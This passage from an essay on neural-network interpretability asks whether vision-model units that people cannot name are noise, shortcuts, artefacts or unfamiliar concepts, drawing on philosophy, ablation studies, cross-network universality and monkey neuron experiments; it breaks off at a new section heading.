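People may still be able to make some sense of the fragile patterns. Buckner describes a 2019 study in which Zhou and Firestone showed people several kinds of adversarial images, including apparent nonsense, and asked which labels a computer would choose. People picked the computer's label well above chance. In another study, altered images misled people who saw them only briefly. Zhou and Firestone hypothesise that networks capture what things look like to people but have never learned to distinguish this from what the things are. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone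 taking it for one. So the phrase "incomprehensible to humans", which Ilyas and colleagues apply to non-robust features, is too strong for at least some of the patterns that fool networks.

### Artefacts and the choice of regularities

Buckner, a philosopher at the University of Houston, objects that the debate considers only random noise and real patterns. Some predictive patterns may instead be artefacts, which arise systematically from the interaction between an instrument and the world. A lens flare shows where a light source is, but the flare is not an object in front of the camera. On a cycling route in Germany, flickering sunlight in one forest gave Buckner migraine auras, and nothing else did during those years. The aura was a perfect sign of that forest on a sunny day, but Buckner's visual system produced it.

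Networks may produce artefacts of their own, which Buckner compares with the Gibbs phenomenon. A sum of smooth waves that approximates a signal with a sudden jump overshoots next to the jump, however many waves it includes. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but misrepresents how high the signal goes. It could therefore help someone time heartbeats from an electrical recording, but someone who relied on it to calibrate a pacemaker's voltage could make a serious mistake. Whether a pattern counts as an artefact thus depends partly on what people want to know.

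The question of which regularities to trust is older than neural networks. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green", but only the second seems a sensible basis for prediction. The definition of grue is more complicated only for someone who starts with "green" and "blue". Someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to define green as grue before t and bleen afterwards. Goodman called predicates that support predictions projectible, and concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in their practices.

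W. V. Quine replied that evolution had shaped people to notice similarities that helped their ancestors survive, which gives some reason to trust them. He also expected mature sciences to replace this inborn sense of similarity with whatever classifications worked best. Buckner argues that non-robust features are unnatural in Quine's sense, since people don't notice them, but could still be projectible. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor instead of the usual human three, and they see contrasts in plumage that looks uniform to people, which may matter to mating.

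Goh distinguishes two kinds of feature, ensembles and containments. Buckner would keep ensembles, which might be textures that people can't recognise, but drop containments, which join unrelated parts as arbitrarily as "grue" does and can always be replaced by a better feature. This defines "valid" without relying on names, though someone still has to work out which kind of feature a unit detects.

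### Concepts without a human counterpart

Freiesleben concludes from the work of Ilyas and colleagues that networks learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that useful non-human concepts greatly outnumber useful human ones. Freiesleben also doubts that networks store concepts in single units. A part of a network represents a concept only if it responds to instances of the concept and if removing or changing it alters how the concept affects the network's predictions. In Bau and colleagues' test, up to 37 units in ResNet matched the label "airplane", which suggests that no single unit represents aeroplanes. If non-human concepts are spread out in the same way, the picture for one unit would show only a fragment of such a concept, so an unreadable picture would be poor evidence for or against it.

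Florian Boge, whose position Freiesleben summarises, denies that networks have concepts. Boge thinks they form functional concept proxies, which play the inferential role of a concept in certain contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. For example, a wheel detector could stand in for the concept *wheel* in recognising cars without any connection to rolling or axles. But Boge accepts that networks may form proxies for scientific concepts that people have not learned and may have no access to. Boge and Freiesleben disagree about what counts as a concept, but both allow that networks may use patterns that people lack.

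Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish unfamiliar concepts from unreachable ones. Some concepts that a machine can use but people can't yet understand would become understandable with effort or a good explanation. The rest are alien concepts, which nobody can effectively translate into human terms. The detectors for changes from fine to coarse detail were unfamiliar until 2020, but they were never alien, because a description and some test images were enough to explain them.

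Ayonrinde and Jaburi also state a Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, people can understand most of what is important, but not necessarily all of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for either form, and present the principle as a conjecture on which interpretability research depends.

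Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, see no reason to expect complete overlap between the patterns networks use and human concepts. They write about language models but apply the argument to learned representations in general. Theorems show that neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. The conditions in these theorems concern properties such as continuity, and none requires the network's intermediate steps to make sense to people. Training on human data should produce many human categories, but it doesn't rule out others.

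They also argue that researchers find mostly familiar concepts because those are what they look for. Network Dissection, for example, can only match a unit to a label on its list. This bias is real, and it means researchers could have missed alien concepts, but it doesn't show that such concepts exist. The paper's examples of alien concepts are all hypothetical.

Another argument is that a network with N possible internal states has 2^N possible ways of dividing them into two groups, far more than people could describe briefly. Ten states give 1,024 divisions. But the same calculation applies to any device with many states, including a pocket calculator, whose workings are well understood. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that the network doesn't use most of these divisions, and that only experiments can show which ones it does use.

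People can have a concept without having a word for it. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, and English speakers can see the difference even though English has one basic word for both. Many unnamed features may likewise be ones that people can understand but have no word for.

### Telling a shortcut from a regularity

A feature can predict the labels in one dataset without being valid, as the example of wolves in snow illustrates. Suppose that a collection has equal numbers of wolves and huskies, and that 95 per cent of the wolves but only 5 per cent of the huskies stand in snow. Let f be +1 for snow and −1 for no snow, and let y be +1 for wolves and −1 for huskies. Then E[y · f(x)] is 0.9, so snow is highly useful by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. A network that used only snow would classify 95 per cent of this collection correctly, but only 5 per cent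 of a collection with the opposite pattern.

Snow is also robust, since no invisible change to the pixels can remove it. So whether a feature is robust or fragile doesn't determine whether it is a shortcut or a sound cue. The experiment with wrong labels can't separate shortcuts from sound cues, because its test photographs came from the same collections as its training photographs. If most pictures of ships came from a website that compressed its files heavily, faint traces of compression would predict ships. A network could learn these traces from images that looked mislabelled and then do well on the test. Most people would have no name for this pattern either, but it would be a property of the website's files rather than of ships.

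The compression traces could meet all three criteria that Pierucci and colleagues propose for finding alien concepts. Researchers must be able to locate the structure repeatedly, intervening on it must change the network's behaviour, and people must be unable to describe it in a stable way. Meeting these criteria would show that the traces affect the network's behaviour, but not whether they carry any information about the subject of the photograph.

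Researchers could first test the feature on photographs from other sources. If it still predicts ships across different websites, cameras and file formats, compression is an unlikely explanation. A better test would vary the object, camera and background separately. Researchers could photograph the same sweaters with several cameras against many backgrounds, then photograph shoes in the same settings. A pattern that appears with the sweaters but not the shoes, whichever camera is used, probably comes from the fabric rather than the camera.

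Artefacts need different tests, because an artefact of the network's own processing could persist through all these changes. Buckner recommends triangulation, checking whether the same feature appears under many different training methods and architectures. It is hard to know which differences matter, since networks that share the design choice responsible for an artefact would also share the artefact. Measuring the feature with an independent instrument avoids this problem. For example, a spectrometer can measure the ultraviolet light that a bird's feathers reflect, even if no person can see it. Similarly, a claim that sweaters have a hidden texture would be much stronger if a microscope found a corresponding regularity in the weave.

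Buckner also proposes testing whether people can use the pattern to control something. Medication that stopped the migraine aura would leave the forest unchanged, which shows that the aura was not part of the forest. If changing the weave of a sweater predictably changed the feature's activation, researchers would have good reason to think the feature tracks the weave. Buckner concedes that this test may be too strict to require in general, because some sciences study stable patterns that nobody can manipulate.

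## Whether networks depend on the units nobody can name

If a unit that nobody can name is only noise, a network should work just as well without it. Under the other explanations, removing the unit should do some damage. A unit that mixes cats and cars helps the network recognise both, and a unit that detects an unfamiliar but predictive texture helps it recognise whatever has that texture. Even a unit that is unreadable because of faulty training may do a job that no other unit does. Researchers test for such damage by ablation, switching a unit off and measuring what the network can no longer do. Damage from ablation counts against the idea that the unit is noise, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right.

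### How ablation works and how it can mislead

Researchers usually measure a unit's importance by setting its output to zero, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and recording how much the network's accuracy drops on a set of test photographs.

Redundancy can hide a unit's importance. Suppose two units each output 1 when a photograph contains fur, and the next layer recognises a dog if their sum exceeds 0.8. Removing either unit leaves a sum of 1, so the network still recognises the dog, but removing both leaves 0, and it no longer does. Someone who tested the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need to detect fur.

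*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) found that removing a single unit from a language model typically had an effect too small to measure. Removing 100 units together increased the prediction error for 90 per cent of the 50 groups tested, even though the individual effects in every group added up to a slight decrease. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) therefore recommends ablating a direction, which removes a feature from all the units that carry it.

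Other units can also compensate if the network is retrained after the ablation. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the units of two ResNets were sorted into ten bands by the size of their weights, and the network was retrained after one band was removed. On CIFAR-10, accuracy recovered after the loss of any band except the one with the largest weights. Without that band, it stayed at chance, about 10 per cent. A network that recovers through retraining may still have used the removed units before the ablation, which ablation without retraining would show.

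The result also depends on the value that replaces the unit's output. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that fixing units at their average activation damaged an image classifier more than setting them to zero. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found the opposite in a small language model choosing between two answers. Setting twelve units to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, but replacing their activations with averages, or with values from other questions, made almost no difference.

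Both results make sense if damage comes from values the network rarely encounters. A unit that outputs 0 for nine images in ten and 10 for the rest has an average of 1, a value it never produces. The units Yavuz studied had nearly the same activation for every question, so zero was the unusual value. The model depended on their steady output, even though it carried almost no information about the question. Removing a vision unit of this kind would harm the network, but the unit would be impossible to name because it would detect nothing.

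If removing a unit lowers a network's accuracy, that counts against the idea that the unit is noise only when the network is tested on new photographs. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising individual pictures. As the researchers removed more units, these networks lost accuracy on their training pictures faster than normal networks did. A network can therefore rely heavily on units that record accidental details of its training pictures.

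### Damage to one class and damage overall

Morcos and colleagues also tested whether networks depend most on units that favour one class. They measured this preference with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for zebras and 1 for everything else scores 0.5, while one that responds only to zebras scores 1.

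Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's error on test images rose. In a small network that read handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with the rise in error (0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing less selective units tended to do more harm. Most of this relationship came from the early layers. They warned that studying highly selective units, or using activation maximisation on single units, could give a misleading picture of how a network works.

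Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test but measured the loss of accuracy for each class separately. One unit in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer each caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when removed.

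Each class had only 200 test photographs, so the worst result among 365 classes will look fairly bad by chance. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the layer. This generally affected the worst-hit class less than removing a unit did, so chance can't explain the whole effect.

The two studies agree about overall accuracy, which never fell by more than 1 point when Zhou and colleagues removed a single unit. They seem to conflict because an average over many classes hides large losses in a few of them. If removing one unit lowers accuracy by 50 points on one of 365 classes and leaves the others unchanged, overall accuracy falls by only 0.14 points. If removing another lowers accuracy by half a point on every class, overall accuracy falls by 0.5 points. The second unit is therefore more than three times as important as the first when measured by overall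 accuracy, but only a hundredth as important when measured by the worst-affected class.

Groups of units show the same contrast. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of place. They ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places. Removing the top four, which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered accuracy on this two-way task from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. The table shows the results of removing larger groups.

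| Units removed | Ski resorts against other places (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network needs very few units to recognise a ski resort, and the pattern held across the 365 classes. On average, removing a class's top 20 units reduced its two-way accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while removing all the others lowered it by only 3.6 points. But the 492 units that the network hardly needs for ski resorts are essential for recognising other places, so a unit that seems unimportant in a test of one class may matter for others.

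### Class-selective units and nameable units

These results are not evidence about nameable units, because a unit's selectivity for a class doesn't determine whether people can name what it detects. Curve detectors have a name but don't favour any class. A unit that responds to an indescribable texture found only in the coats of one breed of dog would have high selectivity and no name. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes and not for features.

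The same distinction limits what can be concluded from the training experiment that Freiesleben cites. Ablation's main weakness is that it removes a unit from a network that has already learned to rely on it. To avoid this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added the average selectivity index to the training objective, with a factor that could reward or penalise it. For a ResNet-18 trained on a small version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 without lowering accuracy below the original. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and a strong reward lowered it to about 25 per cent.

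Training could have reduced the penalty by moving class-selective patterns from single units to other directions. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective directions and found that selectivity had fallen there too, except in the last two convolutional layers. Their result shows that networks can do well with far less class selectivity than they normally learn. We don't know whether the less selective units were harder to name, because nobody asked people to describe them.

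Leavitt and Morcos also cite a 2018 study by Ukita of units that respond to edges of a particular orientation. Removing the most orientation-selective units hurt accuracy more than removing the least selective ones. Orientation is easy to name and has little to do with class, so for this kind of feature, the units that were easier to describe also mattered more to the network's accuracy.

Two of the ablation studies used a measure closer to nameability, the Network Dissection score for how well a unit's active regions match a labelled concept. Zhou and colleagues found that removing poorly matched units from AlexNet reduced overall accuracy slightly more than removing well-matched units, although removing a well-matched unit did more damage to the class it affected most. If poorly matched units were mostly noise, removing them should have done less damage overall.

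The other result looks more favourable to the noise explanation. In VGG-16, Bau and colleagues counted how many classes had each unit among their four most important. Units in the top four for many classes matched concepts best, and those in the top four for one class or none matched less well. But this count ignores small contributions. The 365 classes have 1,460 top-four places for 512 units, and a unit that ranked fifth for every class would get none of them. Removing that unit would do slight damage across many classes, which might explain why poorly matched units mattered overall in AlexNet. Nobody has checked this by applying both measures to the same network.

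Both studies also relied on a fixed list of labels, so some of the poorly matched units probably can be named.

### Idle and duplicated units

Some units appear to be unnecessary. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units mattered for most classes, some for only a few, and some for none. *Frivolous Units* (2019) distinguishes prunable units, which researchers can remove without changing the network's answers, from redundant units, whose activity duplicates that of other units. When researchers made networks wider, the number of such units tended to grow faster than the network itself.

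A unit can be interpretable even if the network doesn't use it. If a network has two identical wheel detectors and the next layer gives one of them a weight of zero, the network doesn't use that one, but people can name it as easily as the other.

An unreadable unit may carry information even if removing it does little harm. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout, a method that switches off a random half of a layer's channels at each training step and so tends to spread information over many channels. Removing any one channel did much less damage to its worst-affected class than in the network trained without dropout, and far fewer channels matched a labelled concept. The layer still carried the information, since overall accuracy was only 2 per cent lower. Each channel was less readable and less necessary because the information was spread over many of them.

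More recently, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, removed units that seemed inactive from LLaVA 1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. They classified its units by their responses to images and text, and labelled "unknown" those that responded weakly to both, even in the examples that activated them most. Removing 14.6 per cent of all units, chosen for their high probability of being unknown, lowered accuracy on 1,000 questions from 65.6 to 58.9 per cent, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 54.3 per cent.

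Weakly active units therefore mattered less than average, but they still mattered as a group. The study uses "unknown" to mean weakly active rather than uninterpretable, so it provides little evidence about units that respond strongly to something nobody can describe.

### Removing units by readability

In a direct test, researchers would ask people to describe a vision model's units, remove the units nobody could describe, and compare the damage with that from removing readable units of similar activity in the same layer. They would need to remove groups as well as single units, try several replacement values, and measure each class separately. Nobody seems to have run this test in 2025 or 2026. Colin and colleagues found no link between readability and task performance, but they compared whole networks, not units within one.

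Research on learned directions has come close to answering this question. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), blurring the parts of a photograph where selected autoencoder features were active weakened an aircraft classifier's evidence more than blurring random parts. But blurring a patch removes everything in it, so the classifier may have used something other than those features in the same place.

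Another approach measures how much of a unit's effect its description accounts for. Tigges and colleagues removed a language-model unit's activations and substituted ones that a second model had predicted from the unit's description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. Oikarinen and Weng made a similar substitution in ResNet-50, but it achieved very little, and a name based only on a channel's strongest activations would leave out most of the channel's effect.

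The evidence is enough to reject the idea that unnameable units are generally noise, though nobody knows how many of them do nothing. The same evidence is a poor test of the view Cammarata defends. During training, a network adjusts its other weights to a messy unit, so removing the unit can do damage even if better training would have made it unnecessary. A fairer test would compare networks of the same size trained to have either readable or unreadable units.

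Checking which classes lose accuracy when a unit is removed could help distinguish a mixed unit from one that responds to a single unfamiliar pattern. When Zhou and colleagues removed one unit from AlexNet, ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles lost the most accuracy. The unit responded to trade signs on a white background, which connects these seemingly unrelated classes. A mixture is more likely if the affected classes share no such pattern and separate groups of earlier units drive the unit's responses to them.

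A drop in accuracy after ablating a unit doesn't show that the pattern it detects is a reliable cue. A network that relies on snow to recognise wolves would also do worse without its snow unit on photographs like those it was trained on.

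## Whether the same unnamed patterns recur in other networks and in brains

If a unit responds to an unnamed pattern because of an accident in training, a second network that starts from different random weights probably won't have such a unit. Other networks are more likely to learn the pattern if it is a useful regularity in photographs. Researchers can check whether it recurs without naming it.

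Whether a pattern recurs in other networks is an imperfect test of whether it is a valid cue. Networks trained on the same photographs may all learn the same shortcut, such as identifying wolves by the snow behind them. A valid cue may also fail to recur, because photographs contain more cues than a network needs. One network might tell two breeds of dog apart by their coats and another by their ears.

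### Matching features between networks

Channel 55 of one network has no special relation to channel 55 of another, so researchers match features by how they respond to the same images. A strict method pairs the features of two networks one to one. A looser method uses regression to predict a feature in one network from a weighted sum of all the features in the other.

The choice between regression and one-to-one matching matters for polysemantic units. Suppose one network has a unit that responds equally to fur and wheels, another has a separate unit for each, and fur and wheels vary independently and by the same amount. Regression gives a perfect match, because the second network's two units can be added together to reproduce the first network's unit. The best one-to-one match has a correlation of only 0.71. A polysemantic unit can therefore pass the regression test even if no other network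 has a unit like it.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* describes another approach, in which a single sparse autoencoder learns a common set of features for several vision models.

### Which features recur

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, studied three sets of trained networks: 20 copies of ResNet-18 that differed only in their random starting weights, 19 networks with different architectures, and nine copies of ResNet-50 trained on different tasks. They divided each layer's activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. This gave more than 200,000 directions, or dimensions. They used regression to predict each dimension's responses to 872 photographs from each of the other networks in its set, and defined its universality as the median correlation between the predicted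 and actual responses. They then made the same predictions from brain scans of eight people who had seen those photographs.

Most dimensions had a universality near zero, even among networks that differed only in their starting weights. A small minority recurred in nearly every network, and the brain scans predicted these best. Universality correlated with similarity to the brain at 0.61 to 0.68, and at 0.29 to 0.40 after the researchers allowed for each component's rank. Keeping only a network's most universal dimensions, fewer than ten of them, had little effect on its overall similarity to the brain.

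The large number of unshared dimensions is less surprising given that Chen and Bonner kept every component, including those along which the activations hardly vary. They note that some may be left over from the random starting weights. Recurrence alone doesn't show that a feature is useful, since twenty untrained networks also shared some dimensions. This happens because even random filters respond to regularities in photographs, but these dimensions were much less similar to the brain.

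To find out whether the features that recur are the ones people can name, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 models:

1. They ran 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object through each model and recorded the activations just before the output.
2. For each model, they calculated how similar the activations were for every pair of photographs.
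3. They approximated these similarities with 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a score of zero or more.
4. For each pair of models, they matched the dimensions one to one in the way that gave the best total agreement.
5. They averaged each dimension's agreement with its partners in the other 161 models and corrected the result for chance.

A score of 1 would mean that every model had the same dimension. The highest score was 0.54, while repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most widespread dimensions recurred only partly across models.

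The researchers then showed people the top 64 photographs for each of 1,059 representative dimensions. Raters found no interpretable pattern in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions but in only 4 per cent of the most universal ones. The trend was the same at three earlier depths in the networks.

This is the most direct evidence available, and it counts against the idea that most unnamed features are regularities any good network would discover. But it doesn't show that they are accidents, because Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover features in superposition. If two networks mix the same nameable features in different ways, their dimensions will be uninterpretable and will differ between the networks.

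The method is also insensitive to faint patterns, because they contribute little to the overall similarity between photographs. The fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied transferred between five architectures, so some patterns that people don't notice do recur, but this method would barely detect them. Nameable categories also have many chances to appear, because the collection contains twelve photographs of each of 1,854 familiar objects.

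The unshared dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarity structure as the universal ones did. A model's average universality was almost uncorrelated with its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04). A network can evidently classify well with many dimensions that other networks lack and people can't interpret.

Unnamed features can also be widespread. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports that different people's brains share dimensions of visual activity across nearly four orders of magnitude, from the few strongest to thousands of weaker ones. People are unlikely to have a description for each of them.

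### Dimensions behind human judgements

People's judgements also produce a few dimensions that experts can't label. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used 4.7 million judgements in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. To get comparable choices from VGG-16, they found the two images with the most similar activations and counted the third as the odd one out. They then looked for a small set of dimensions that would predict people's choices, and another that would predict the network's.

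The method gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two experts judged five of the human dimensions and six of the network's to be unclear. People and the network differed more in the dimensions the experts could interpret. Most of the human ones concerned meaning, such as whether something is food, while the network's were more often visual, such as round, green or stringy, or mixed the two. The number of unclear dimensions may be low partly because the method kept only dimensions it could reproduce reliably.

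People and networks can also disagree in ways that ordinary photographs don't reveal. Ilyas and colleagues exposed such disagreements with images that matched a photograph in the network's internal representation but looked different to people.

### Activation maximisation with living neurons

Researchers can search for the image that most excites a neuron in an animal's brain, much as they do for a unit in a network. The main obstacle is that they can't calculate a gradient, because nobody knows the strengths of all the connections leading to the neuron. In an older approach, which Kobatake and Tanaka used in 1994, researchers choose a picture that already excites the neuron and systematically alter the picture. This approach depends on choosing a good starting picture.

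Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, replaced the gradient with trial and error:

1. A generator network produces 40 images of random grey textures, each from its own code.
2. A monkey looks at a fixed point while each image appears for a tenth of a second, and an electrode records how strongly the neuron fires.
3. The computer keeps the ten codes that produced the strongest responses. It makes 30 new ones by combining and randomly changing the previous codes, with a preference for the successful ones.
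4. The monkey sees the new images, and the cycle repeats up to 250 times over one to three hours.

The team ran 46 such searches in six monkeys, recording from the inferior temporal cortex with electrodes that each picked up one neuron or several. Responses to the synthetic images rose significantly in 45 searches. In 25, the best synthetic image and the best comparison photograph or drawing produced significantly different responses, and the response to the synthetic image was stronger in 24 of those. Some of the synthetic images resembled monkeys' faces, and one neuron's image looked a little like an animal-care worker in a protective mask. Others contained no identifiable object.

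These images probably reflect the neurons and not just the generator. Separate searches for the same neuron produced similar images. Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual input, prefer edges of particular orientations, and the images mostly matched those preferences. Photographs that resembled a neuron's synthetic image also excited that neuron more than other photographs did. However, the neurons tolerated changes in size, position and rotation less well for synthetic images than for photographs, so their behaviour near their peak response was not typical.

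In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) designed images using an artificial network as a model of the monkey's visual system. When monkeys saw these images, the targeted sites in V4, an intermediate visual area, fired above their naturally occurring levels. The image that most strongly activates a unit can therefore be unlike any photograph, even in a visual system that works well.

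### Face neurons and images without faces

Some neurons in the inferior temporal cortex respond much more strongly to faces than to other objects. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, tested whether the images that excite them most look like faces. They called a neuron face-selective if

(r_face − r_other) / (r_face + r_other) > 0.5

where r_face and r_other are its average responses to faces and to other objects, after subtracting its background activity. A neuron that responds three times as strongly to faces scores exactly 0.5.

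The search produced images that excited these neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces did. One neuron fired 26 times a second above its background rate for human faces and 64 times for its synthetic images. The researchers then asked people whether each image contained a face and, in a separate experiment, how face-like it was from 1 to 5.

| Image | "Yes, there is a face" | Average rating |
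|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Synthetic images from face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Synthetic images from other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The generator could redraw faces recognisably, so its style can't explain the low scores. When people described the face neurons' images in one word, the most common answer, "monkey", made up only 14 per cent of answers. People agreed about as little on abstract drawings.

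Bardon and colleagues conclude that the neurons respond to visual features that usually accompany faces, not to the concept of a face. They acknowledge that the neurons were from monkeys but the viewers were human, and that monkeys might see the images differently. "Face" still usefully describes how the neurons respond to ordinary pictures, because their responses rose with ratings of how face-like the pictures were (an average correlation of 0.44).

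An image that doesn't look like a face may still contain a feature with a simple name. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* reports that a single facial feature, such as the eyes or mouth, dominated the responses of most of the neurons studied. But a list of parts may not fully describe what such neurons respond to, because Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone found in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* that they are also sensitive to relationships between objects.

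### One neuron and two image generators

Many neurons in the monkey's visual system also respond to photographs of seemingly unrelated things, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Like InceptionV1's cat-and-car unit, such a neuron might represent several different things or detect a small shape that they share. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, investigated this by running two simultaneous searches for images that activate the same recording site. One search used a generator that tends to produce textures, and the other used one that produces realistic objects.

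The table shows how many of the 154 paired searches significantly raised the firing rate, by brain area.

| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferior temporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In the temporal cortex, when both searches succeeded, the final responses were almost identical (0.821 and 0.820 of the maximum), although the images often looked very different. For one site, the texture search ended with a brown curved surface, and the object search ended with a bird-like creature on grass, its neck curved in a similar way. Wang and Ponce therefore favour shared local features over superposition as the explanation. Someone who saw only the second image would probably have named the wrong feature. In *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons 'want'* (2026), Wang told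 the Harvard Gazette that calling something a "cat neuron" can be a trap.

The support for shared features is real but slight. On a standard measure of similarity, pairs of images from the same site averaged 0.414 and pairs from different sites averaged 0.397, a difference of about a fifth of the usual variation between pairs. Some sites combined the activity of several neurons, so a site could respond to unrelated things even if each neuron did not.

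In the same test on artificial networks, units in every layer Wang and Ponce examined, including the output layer, reached higher activations with the texture generator. The gap narrowed in later layers but never closed, whereas it did close in the monkeys' temporal cortex. An indescribable texture in a network's feature visualisation may therefore reflect a preference that neurons at a comparable stage of the brain don't share.

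### Describing monkey neurons in words

Many neurons in earlier visual areas seem to have usable descriptions. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, studied 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4 through "digital twins", networks trained to predict each neuron's response to an image. They used the twins to find the 15 ImageNet pictures predicted to excite each neuron most and the 15 predicted to excite it least. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned the pictures and summarised what each group had in common. An image generator then drew new pictures from the summary, and the computer shifted, scaled and rotated them to suit the neuron.

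For 96.1 per cent of the neurons in both V4 and V1, the best new picture produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images. Random pictures, adjusted in the same way, did so for 8 to 9 per cent. At the 99th percentile, the figures were 84.4 per cent for V4 and 80.6 per cent for V1, against less than 1 per cent for random pictures. The descriptions therefore contain information about what excites the neurons.

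Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked almost as well in V4, but much less well in V1. They brought the predicted response below the 5th percentile for 97.6 per cent of the V4 neurons tested and 56.6 per cent of those in V1. Lad and colleagues suggest that some V1 features may be too fine to describe in words.

These percentages are shares of neurons. They do not measure how much of the variation in a neuron's response across photographs its description predicts, which could be far less. Even the 99th percentile is easier to reach than the responses to the pictures the descriptions were based on, because about 12,000 of the 1.2 million ImageNet pictures lie above it. The researchers tested the descriptions on the digital twins rather than on living neurons, so any error in the twins carries over to the results.

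A comparison of whole populations of V4 neurons shows that captions lose some information about the pictures that activate the neurons most. The researchers measured how similar every pair of neurons was, first by their activity and then by the captions of the pictures that activated them most. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.36. The correlation was 0.52 when the researchers used a vision model's representation of the pictures instead of the captions.

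The results are compatible with those of Ponce and colleagues, whose strangest images came from the inferior temporal cortex, which Lad and colleagues did not study. They are also compatible with mixing in the brain. Klindt and colleagues analysed three sets of brain recordings and found that combinations of neurons tended to have more coherent top images than single neurons. They suggest that the brain may use superposition, though they judged coherence with an automatic measure.

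### What brains can show about a network's features

Monkeys see well, yet the monkey experiments found that some of their neurons respond most strongly to images that people can't identify. A visual system with good features can therefore have units that people can't name, so an unreadable picture is not enough to show that a network's unit is faulty.

Brains have unnamed features too, but that doesn't show that a network's unnamed features are sound, because the two sets may have little in common. In the 162 models that Mahner's group compared in 2026, those with more universal dimensions were better at predicting both the activity of monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (a correlation of 0.74) and people's odd-one-out choices (0.76). When the researchers split each model's dimensions in half, the more universal half predicted 42 per cent of human choices and the other half 37 per cent, compared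 with 33 per cent for guessing. The unnamed dimensions were mostly among the less universal ones, so on average they probably resemble biological vision less than the named ones do.

Some units may be exceptions to that average. The brain scans that Chen and Bonner used combine the activity of many neurons at each point, so they could miss a match between one unit and a few cells. A specific match is also much better evidence for a particular feature than a general resemblance between brains and networks. One candidate comes from mice. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* suggests that changes between fine and coarse detail could help mice detect boundaries, which is what the high-low frequency detectors do in InceptionV1.

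## Whether people can learn to recognise and name these patterns

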